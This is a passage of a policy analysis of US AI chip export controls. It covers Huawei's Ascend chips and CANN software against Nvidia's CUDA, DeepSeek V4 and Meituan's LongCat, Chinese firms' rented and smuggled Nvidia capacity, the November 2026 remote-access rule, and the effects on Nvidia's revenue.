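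The account rests on unnamed sources. Epoch AI treats the failure as evidence that CANN is immature, though unreliable chips or links between them could have contributed. Whatever the cause, one of China's most capable teams could not complete a large training run in 2025, even with the supplier's engineers on site.

### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

Chinese software did much better at inference. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and that Huawei said within hours that its whole line of large Ascend systems was ready to run it. Shan and colleagues found that CANN and CUDA were the only platforms with working, optimised support on the first day, and that Huawei's chips have run part of DeepSeek's own service since then. DeepSeek's earlier V3 and R1 models had worked from the start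 only on CUDA.

TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a longer list, including the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. The lists probably differ because the sources define support differently. AMD's chips also ran V4 on the first day, but far too slowly to be useful.

DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not American chipmakers, early access to V4. AI Proem's *Part 2* reports a common view in the market that DeepSeek also delayed the release by almost three months so that V4 would run properly on Ascend. V4 worked on Nvidia's chips at once even without this head start, because DeepSeek and many others already write and publish code for CUDA. V4 is therefore good evidence that Huawei can support one important model when the developer cooperates, but much weaker evidence that CANN could support whatever model appears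 next.

It is unclear whether Ascend chips trained V4, because DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used. Huawei said that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Training includes both pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training, which refines it. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not say which stage it meant, so its statement could be true even if Nvidia's chips did all the pre-training. Much of post-training is inference, in which the model writes many answers and other models score them. Post-training on Ascend is plausible, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes doing this with the V4 models on one of Huawei's SuperPoDs.

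According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to V4-Flash. Demand from developers and business customers is roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting DeepSeek's free chatbot. The Ascend chips could therefore handle most or all of that demand, and much of the post-training as well.

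### What an outside user met

Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips without DeepSeek's inside knowledge. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes two jobs. In one, V4-Flash graded tens of thousands of answers from each of 20 other models. In the other, a version with an image-reading component answered questions about pictures.

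Yu had to make 12 repairs to vLLM-Ascend. Many of the faults appeared only when Yu combined features that Huawei's standard text set-up does not use together. One fault made the model's answers worse without any error message. V4 carries several parallel versions of each token's data from layer to layer, but when Yu split the model into two stages, vLLM-Ascend merged those versions at the boundary and made identical copies on the other side.

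Yu also switched off several features meant to speed up the system because they caused errors or made it unstable. Under sustained load the chips sometimes stopped with memory faults, so Yu ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. Total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

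Both jobs eventually worked, and the image model matched or beat a reference version on two standard tests. Yu concluded that engineering effort is the main cost of using Ascend, ahead of hardware. The study covers one machine, one software version and two deliberately difficult jobs, and Yu did not run the same jobs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's own engine also failed on the larger V4 model at first, but Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang instead, while Ascend users have fewer alternatives.

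The feedback loop depends on repairs like Yu's, but each one fits a particular version of the plugin, and an update can break it. If users don't share their repairs, every new customer runs into the same faults.

### LongCat 2.0

The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a company better known for food delivery. *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (Open Source For You, 2026) reports that Huawei says it pre-trained openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, entirely on its own Ascend 910B chips. But an outside company's success would be stronger evidence, because Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does.

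Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. Meituan says in its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens, took millions of accelerator-days, and never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of a fault.

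Cunningham checked whether the account was plausible. By a standard approximation, pre-training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so LongCat needed 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan had said that each of its chips has less memory than the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B or a similar chip from another maker.

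Cunningham then assumed that the chips achieved 30 per cent of their rated speed, a figure Huawei had reported for one of its own training runs, and lost a further 25 to 60 per cent of the time to failures and delays. This gives about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, which roughly fits Meituan's description. Because the speed figure comes from Huawei, the calculation supports the claim that such a run is possible but does not show how well Meituan's run went. Meituan has not published the run's duration, the speed achieved or the number of failures.

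Meituan seems to have designed LongCat around its chips' weaknesses. The model reads memory in long continuous runs, which suit the hardware better than scattered reads. About 135 billion of its parameters form a table of common word sequences, so it can look some things up instead of calculating them. Meituan says grouping up to 48 machines into tightly connected units raised training speed by about 30 per cent.

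LongCat is a competent model but not a leading one. Meituan reports that it scores 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, against 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan does not name the chipmaker. If the chips are Ascend 910Bs, LongCat is the strongest evidence so far that an outside company can train at scale on CANN. If another firm made them, it is evidence about Chinese chips generally but not about CANN.

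### How many Ascend chips replace one GB300

Liang reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips do the work of one current Nvidia chip. Cunningham tested that ratio against the GB300, the chip in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and found that it holds for inference but not for training.

| What is compared | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 |
| Arithmetic on paper | About 5 |
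| Inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Training in practice | 8 to 10 |

The gap is smaller for inference because inference depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei is behind by a factor of only about two. Cunningham's model of the two systems gives a ratio of 2.9 to 3.3 for the 950DT, which falls between the memory gap and the arithmetic gap. Cunningham also estimates that the two chips use about the same energy per token, although Huawei needs more chips, networking equipment and space.

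Training depends more on arithmetic speed, where Huawei trails Nvidia by a factor of about five. (The gap is nearly sevenfold in the 4-bit format, which matters less for training.) All the chips in a training cluster also have to exchange updates continually, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. For a fivefold gap on paper to become an eight- to tenfold gap in practice, Nvidia's clusters would have to turn 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of their rated arithmetic speed into useful work as Huawei's do.

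Huawei could remove that factor with better software and more reliable systems. Even with perfect software, it would need about five 950DTs to match one GB300, because the rest of the gap is in the chips, which the manufacturing controls hold back. These figures are estimates from a model rather than results of side-by-side tests, and the training ratio is less well supported because it relies on Huawei's report of 30 per cent efficiency.

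At this training ratio, large projects are slow but still possible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of a project's total computing, because researchers also test designs and train smaller versions first. A lab using Ascend chips therefore runs fewer experiments in the same time, which may hurt it more than the longer final run.

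### What slows the loop

Chinese labs use Ascend chips for easier work. Cunningham judges that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia's chips for their most important training runs, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs choose Nvidia when they can get it. Pre-training demands the most from communication between chips and from reliability, so it exposes faults that inference does not. As long as labs pre-train on Nvidia's chips, CANN improves mainly as a platform for inference.

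The first lab to adopt Ascend finds faults that later adopters can avoid, so each lab would rather let another go first. DeepSeek could delay V4, but AI Proem argues that most Chinese labs cannot do the same, because they have to release products, earn money and raise funds. The shortage of Nvidia chips pushes labs to adopt Ascend despite this reluctance, much as fear of being cut off from foreign tools pushed chip factories to buy domestic ones, but the pressure weakens whenever foreign chips become available.

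Chinese chipmakers also repeat much of the same software work. TrendForce's list includes eight that adapted V4 or V4-Flash to their own chips. By IDC's count, companies other than Huawei supplied more than half of the cards competing with Nvidia's in China in the first half of 2026, and fixes to Huawei's CANN software don't help the people using those companies' cards.

A lab cannot easily combine these chips into one large training cluster either, because they use different software, communication systems and number formats. The chips can still run experiments, tests and inference, which leaves the big Ascend clusters free for training. Several Chinese platforms help labs spread separate jobs across different chips, and vendor-neutral software layers may in time reduce the duplicated work. The programme of a PyTorch conference in Shanghai in September 2026 included a Cambricon engineer's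 talk on making PyTorch independent of any one chip (Linux Foundation, 2026). If this effort succeeds, the same model code could run on many Chinese chips, but also on Nvidia's.

### What would show that the loop is working

The next few models will be better tests of CANN than V4 was. If a lab that has not worked with Huawei releases a new design and it runs well on Ascend within a day or two, CANN will have begun to benefit from other people's work, as CUDA does. More fixes from outside Huawei would also be evidence of this, as would users who combine features as Yu did and find little to fix. Another launch-day announcement of support after months of private preparation would be weak evidence.

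Training efficiency is easier to measure. If the same Ascend chips go from replacing a tenth of a GB300 in training to replacing a sixth, software and operations must have improved, because the hardware has not changed. This would be visible only if labs published their training times and failure rates, which Meituan has not done.

The most convincing sign that Chinese software can replace CUDA would be a leading lab pre-training its main model on Ascend when it could have used good Nvidia chips. Chinese firms want to buy the H200s held up in Hong Kong, which suggests that most would not yet make that choice. DeepSeek has worked closely with Huawei since at least 2025 but still has not said which chips it used to pre-train V4.

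## Foreign chips that still reach Chinese firms

Chinese labs can put off pre-training on Ascend because they still have access to Nvidia chips. They buy the ones that Washington permits, rent better ones in data centres abroad, and get others from smugglers. Every such chip weakens both effects of the controls, because it eases the shortage and keeps its users on CUDA, where they have less reason to work on a domestic platform.

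In the earlier example of denial and substitution, controls cut a country's computing power from 100 units a year to 50, of which 20 were domestic. If its firms also rent 20 units abroad, their loss shrinks from 50 units to 30, and the domestic share of the computing power they use falls from 40 to 29 per cent.

### Permitted, rented and smuggled chips

Few H200s reached Chinese buyers, but Nvidia also sells weaker cards in China that it designed for workstations and games. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the buyers and attributes the demand partly to CUDA. These cards may account for many of the 678,000 cards that IDC counted in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of an upcoming model, the RTX Pro 5500, which is nearly as many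 cards as Nvidia shipped to China in all of 2025. Chinese regulators are still examining whether buyers need them.

Such cards suit simpler work, and Chinese firms go abroad to train large models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in May that Alibaba and ByteDance had relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Data-centre workers told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many companies now train abroad and run inference at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). This helps explain why Ascend chips are used heavily for inference in China but little for pre-training.

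The rental business grew quickly. Customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor at the end of 2023, and for more than 2,300 by the summer of 2026. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 processors from the American company Oracle in Southeast Asia. If these are all Nvidia B300s, they have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s, or more than a quarter of the computing power of the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

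Washington could have restricted these rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports. Carnegie Endowment researchers think it held back because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed that view. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had trained the model on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand. He also accused Moonshot of distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS then began to map which Chinese firms were renting Nvidia chips abroad.

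Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power at the time. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000, and courts have not yet tested most of them. Epoch AI estimated the total both from the alleged cases (median about 530,000) and from the size of the resale market inside China (median about 700,000). The results are fairly close, but both methods depend on press investigations, so they could miss the same smuggling.

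Customs records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Differences in how the two countries record goods could account for some of the gap.

Enforcement has grown from a small base. The Justice Department has charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, and wants 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress pays for them.

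On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That denial covers only what Nvidia believed, so it doesn't show how much smuggling took place.

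### Adding up the computing power

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how much computing power Chinese AI firms would have at the end of the year. The shares below come from 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, and the last category is the remainder.

| Source of computing power | Share | H100-equivalents, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
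| Rented abroad | 24% | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 22% | 1.0 million |
| Chinese chips and legal imports | 54% | 2.5 million |
| Total | 100% | 4.6 million |

IFP rounds the rented part to 1 million. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres account for a larger share, about 30 per cent.

It is fairer to compare Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents with the growth in rented capacity than with the total of 1 million, which includes chips that data centres installed in earlier years. Before the November rule, IFP expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That would have added 1.8 million in a year, about twice Huawei's 2026 output.

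IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by then, so rentals would have supplied more than two-fifths of the increase. US-designed chips would have supplied about 65 per cent of the total, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

These figures are rough, and other estimates differ. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) finds that customers can rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites a figure of 670,000 for China's share, about 7 per cent of that market, and calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced computing power by 60 per cent. That implies China had only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own, against the 3.5 million in IFP's count for the end of 2026. Different dates and different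 definitions of "advanced" chips probably explain part of the gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know the true figure unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

### After the November rule

Chinese firms reacted within days when BIS announced its remote-access rule in November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. According to 정, Moonshot expects the time between its main models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign computing power. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but is having trouble finishing it.

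Companies have reasons to exaggerate such effects, since they can use the rule to excuse delays and argue for licences. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. But suppliers and lenders, who have less reason to exaggerate, have also pulled back. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. DAMAC, an Emirati company that has supplied Alibaba with Nvidia capacity, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

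Chinese chips cannot fill the gap soon, because Huawei already lacks the memory to make more of them. Chinese firms will therefore have less computing power at first. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax will probably suffer most, because they would have to rent from their rivals Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, which own data centres in China.

The rule may also help CANN improve more than earlier controls did. Labs that served users on Ascend could still train on rented Nvidia chips, so Huawei missed out on training work, which exposes the most faults. A lab that loses its rented chips has to pre-train on Ascend, buy smuggled chips or wait.

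Chinese firms might also rent chips in data centres inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage this. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and domestic rentals by treating remote access itself as an export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate.

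### The argument for selling weaker chips

Some argue that Washington should let Nvidia sell China chips a step behind the best, so that Chinese firms stay dependent on American technology. In his statement to the Senate, Huang similarly argued that the world should build its AI on American technology, while the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country.

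The argument depends on four premises. Chinese firms must be able to buy the chips, which is up to Beijing as well as Washington. The purchases must draw engineers or money away from domestic platforms. The delay to those platforms must be worth more to the United States than the added computing power is to China. Finally, the dependence must last, but the United States can use it as leverage only by threatening to cut off supply, and every threat gives buyers another reason to prepare for a cut-off.

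The H20 is the best evidence for the argument. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American restrictions of April 2025. Together these chips had the processing power of only about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200, which matches the H100 on this measure, so the imports came to roughly 1.4 million chips. Nvidia kept a great many users while supplying little computing power, though the H20's fast memory made it more useful for inference than its processing power suggests.

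From April 2025, under that year's restrictions, Chinese companies moved more of their training to rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techzine. Nvidia lost market share inside China, but training teams stayed on CUDA because they could still rent its chips. The episode therefore does not show what they would have done without any access to Nvidia.

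The H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so it adds more computing power for each user it keeps on Nvidia's platform than a weaker chip would. McGuire estimated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. That is about 3.4 times Huawei's 2026 output. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split the chips equally and each had put its share in one data centre, each data centre would have been almost three times as powerful as the largest one running in late 2025.

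The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the same objection in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, adding that no Chinese company could make a chip as good. IFP had estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. It expected that advantage to shrink dramatically if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer chip. President Trump refused to allow those sales.

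Beijing has refused to admit most H200s, so the effect of large sales is still unknown. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found no sign that the H200 policy was altering China's drive to build its own AI technology. The policy was only weeks old then, but Beijing's later behaviour supports that finding.

Whether an imported chip takes a sale from Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese makers now sell everything they produce, so an imported H200 adds all its computing power to China's supply and takes little revenue from them. It can slow the rival ecosystem only by giving engineers a reason to keep working on CUDA. If Chinese output doubles or triples by 2028, imports would replace more domestic chips and add less to the total, which would strengthen the case for selling. But the permitted chip would also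 have to improve every year, because Chinese firms will stop buying weak Nvidia chips once they can get enough good Ascends.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts that Washington will choose a policy somewhere in between. If chip supply then stops and starts, the policy could serve both aims badly, because China would get some of the computing power while its firms would keep preparing for the next cut-off.

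### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

China is about four years behind in chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's flagship AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind the best American ones.

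McGuire's figures help show how odd this is. The computing power behind a leading training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in 6.5 months and takes nearly two years to grow by a factor of 16. If computing power alone decided quality, Chinese models would be almost two years behind.

The sixteenfold figure probably overstates the gap between individual labs. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be 74 million, but the world's stock is unlikely to be much above 50 million. The figure must therefore leave out some of the chips that Chinese firms use or count something narrower, such as training clusters. If it leaves out rented and smuggled chips, those chips are part of the explanation. With every chip counted, the American advantage could still be as much as tenfold, but Moonshot competes with Anthropic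 or OpenAI, each of which has only part of the American total.

IFP counts distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, among the key factors that have let Chinese labs narrow the gap. Distillation gives a lab some of the benefit of another developer's computing power. If it explains most of why the gap is small, chip controls can do little to widen the gap, because the lab needs access to the American model more than it needs chips. A lab that depends on copying would also find it hard to take the lead. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

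Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to distillation and loopholes in the controls, but also to the talent of Chinese researchers. Its praise for that talent may be more credible than its complaints, because it competes with these labs and says Moonshot and others copied its models. Published work also provides independent evidence of the talent. DeepSeek wrote faster kernels for its mixture-of-experts models, and Meituan designed LongCat around the weaknesses of its chips. If such engineering explains most of the gap's small size, Chinese labs may have learned to use computing power better because of the chip shortage.

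The gap on some tasks can also be larger than the 6.5-month average. In the simulated network break-in, for example, Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models. Chinese labs may be closest on short questions, where a distilled model has the most examples to learn from, and further behind on long tasks.

The November rule will help to separate these explanations. If rented chips kept Chinese models close, the gap should widen during 2027 as leases end. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. But a crackdown on distillation is happening at the same time, so a wider gap would fit either cause. If the gap instead stayed near six months after both measures had taken hold, that would point to talent and efficient design, provided that Chinese labs had not replaced the lost capacity with licensed or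 smuggled chips.

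## What American suppliers lose

Some critics argue that the controls also weaken the American lead because American firms that lose Chinese sales earn less, spend less on research and end up closer to their rivals. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* contains a cautious version of this argument, in which lost market share eventually cuts the revenue that pays for the next generation of technology. The argument has not held for Nvidia so far, because its growth elsewhere has far outweighed the Chinese sales it lost.

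### Nvidia's revenue and research

The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from Nvidia's annual reports for fiscal years ending in January. The figures for China include Hong Kong and gaming chips. They are based on customers' billing addresses, which are not always where the chips end up.

| Year to January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
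| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% | 12.9 |

The first chip controls took effect in October 2022. Nvidia's Chinese revenue then tripled in two years, since the company could still sell weakened chips there. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

Nvidia's sales in China collapsed only in 2025. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, when Washington began to require a licence to export them to China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) puts the resulting charge at $5.5 billion, which was Nvidia's first estimate. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the parts. In the quarter to October it sold only about $50 million of H20s, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation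 Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Its total revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $57 billion between those two quarters.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $2.4 billion, or about 2 per cent, came from licensed chips sold to China. In August, it had forecast $108 billion, assuming it would sell no data-centre processors to China. Without the China sales, it would still have beaten that forecast by more than $5 billion.

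Research spending has not suffered either. Nvidia's operating expenses rose from $5.8 billion in the October quarter of 2025 to $9.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Research made up about four-fifths of these expenses in the year to January 2025. In the October quarter of 2026, Nvidia also paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses. It could lose several billion dollars of sales and protect its research budget by buying back fewer shares.

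### When lost sales would start to hurt

Nvidia lost so little because other customers wanted the chips. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that cloud companies had sold all their capacity and that even Nvidia's older chips were fully in use, as TrendForce reported.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, customers outside China want 130, and Chinese customers want 20. A ban on sales to China costs Nvidia almost nothing, because it sells all 100 elsewhere, though perhaps at a slightly lower price. If demand outside China falls to 90, Nvidia loses 10 sales because of the ban, and if that demand falls to 70, Nvidia loses 20. The H20 was an exception during the shortage because Nvidia had designed it for China and had few other buyers for it.

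The ban would therefore begin to hurt if American cloud companies cut their spending, or if they moved enough orders to AMD or to their own chips to leave Nvidia with spare supply. Nvidia has made itself more vulnerable to such a fall by raising its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is about 13 times the cost of the goods it sold that quarter. In a slump, Nvidia would have to pay for chips and memory it could not use, and Chinese buyers would be worth far more to it than they are now.

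Estimates of very large losses assume that American firms stop selling chips to China altogether, which goes beyond the AI chip controls. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models American chip firms losing between a tenth and all of their Chinese revenue. If they lost all of it, their sales would fall by $77 billion in the first year. That figure covers every kind of semiconductor, including many that American firms may still sell to China.

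### What the studies of American firms found

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines what happened to American suppliers after BIS restricted their Chinese customers. It matches Chinese organisations on three BIS lists, including the Entity List, with records of who supplies whom. It then compares the affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

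The affected suppliers cut more ties than the rules required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further controls, or that unlisted customers would pass goods on to listed ones. The suppliers did not make up the loss by finding more customers in the United States or allied countries.

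The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent relative to what wider market movements predicted, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample. Over the following years, their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent compared with similar firms. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

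The comparison with similar firms makes these results fairly convincing about customer listings, but they are weaker evidence about AI chips. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* treats the study as the one prominent study of how the controls affected the American chip industry, although the study covers all industries. Its data on company finances end in 2022, so they barely reach the first chip rules. Those rules also restrict products across a whole country instead of naming customers. The main estimates leave out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most, which probably makes the average harm look larger. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

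The study does not measure research spending. The affected suppliers kept investment in buildings and equipment steady but cut staff, and a chip designer's main investment is its engineers. The steady capital spending is therefore weak evidence that they protected their long-term plans.

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation*, Andreas Schumacher used companies' calls with investors to sort the 30 members of a leading semiconductor share index by whether the controls had affected them. Schumacher then compared research spending in the two years before and after each round of controls.

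| Controls | Growth in research spending, affected firms | Growth in research spending, other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Chip and tool controls, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

Affected firms also increased their patent filings by 21 per cent after 2019, compared with 12 per cent for the others. The study's introduction reports faster patent growth among firms affected in 2022 too, but Schumacher had no patent data for that period because filings take 18 months to become public.

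The 68 per cent does not mean that the controls helped, and research might have grown even faster without them. Washington restricted the chips and tools that AI data centres need, and the companies that sell them were growing fastest anyway. Schumacher offers this as one explanation, along with government subsidies and the companies' large market shares. The choice of companies may also make the results look better than they should, since Schumacher used the index as it stood in September 2024, which may have left out firms that had shrunk badly by then.

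A bigger limit is that the study covers only the two years after October 2022, before the H20 cut-off of 2025, and Nvidia's Chinese revenue was rising for most of that period. The study shows that chip companies kept investing while they could still sell weaker products to China. Nvidia's results since then suggest that it could keep investing after losing nearly all its Chinese data-centre sales, but only during an extraordinary boom.

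The two studies are reasonably consistent, since the ordinary firms in the New York Fed data struggled to replace their Chinese customers, while AI chip companies had other buyers waiting. Toolmakers may fall somewhere in between. They also benefit from the AI boom, but Chinese factories are already designing American tools out of their production lines and may not buy them again once they have learned to work without them.

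### Huang's argument about CUDA

Nvidia's software lead depends on developers writing for CUDA, so the company could lose that lead without losing revenue. Jensen Huang has called the loss of the Chinese market a "horrible outcome" for the United States, according to The Next Web, because it ends a dependence on CUDA that took two decades to build. A Chinese platform that gained those developers could become a rival outside China too.

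Chinese engineers contribute a lot that Nvidia's users rely on, and Hugging Face lists several examples. Mooncake, the tool that AMD users once had to build for themselves, grew out of work by Moonshot's Kimi team. ByteDance published verl, a library for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). DeepSeek's GRPO method made that kind of training cheaper, and an OpenAI research lead credited it with speeding up work at most American labs. If Chinese labs stopped testing such tools on Nvidia's chips, American developers would lose some of the free engineering that makes CUDA attractive.

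So far they have not stopped, since they still prefer Nvidia's chips for pre-training. Huang's argument is therefore a forecast of what will happen if they lose access altogether. The November rule on rented chips makes that loss more likely.

Nvidia has an interest in the argument because it earns money on every chip it sells to China, whether or not the buyers stay dependent. It also bears none of the harm if those chips help a Chinese lab or the Chinese military. The argument could still be right, but presenting chip sales as a national benefit leaves out the computing power China would gain.

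FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. That is true, but it does not fully answer Huang, whose complaint is about what Chinese companies buy rather than Beijing's ambitions.

The revenue Nvidia gives up also matters more to Huawei than to Nvidia. An extra $10 billion of Chinese orders would have been about 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. It would be more than 80 per cent of the $12 billion Huawei expects from AI chips in all of 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Once Huawei can make enough chips to fill such orders, the revenue could pay for a large part of its research.

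### Can Huawei sell abroad?

Huang's forecast matters most if Huawei competes outside China. Its early attempts there were small. In 2025 it offered a few thousand older Ascend 910Bs to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had not closed a deal. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement the next day. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

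Huawei has few chips to export because Chinese customers already buy everything it makes. If it exported a tenth of the chips Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, that would be 150,000 chips, equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, or 0.4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Huawei also now offers less performance per dollar than Nvidia, even in memory bandwidth, where its chips come closest. A foreign buyer who can freely order Nvidia's chips has little commercial reason to choose Huawei's.

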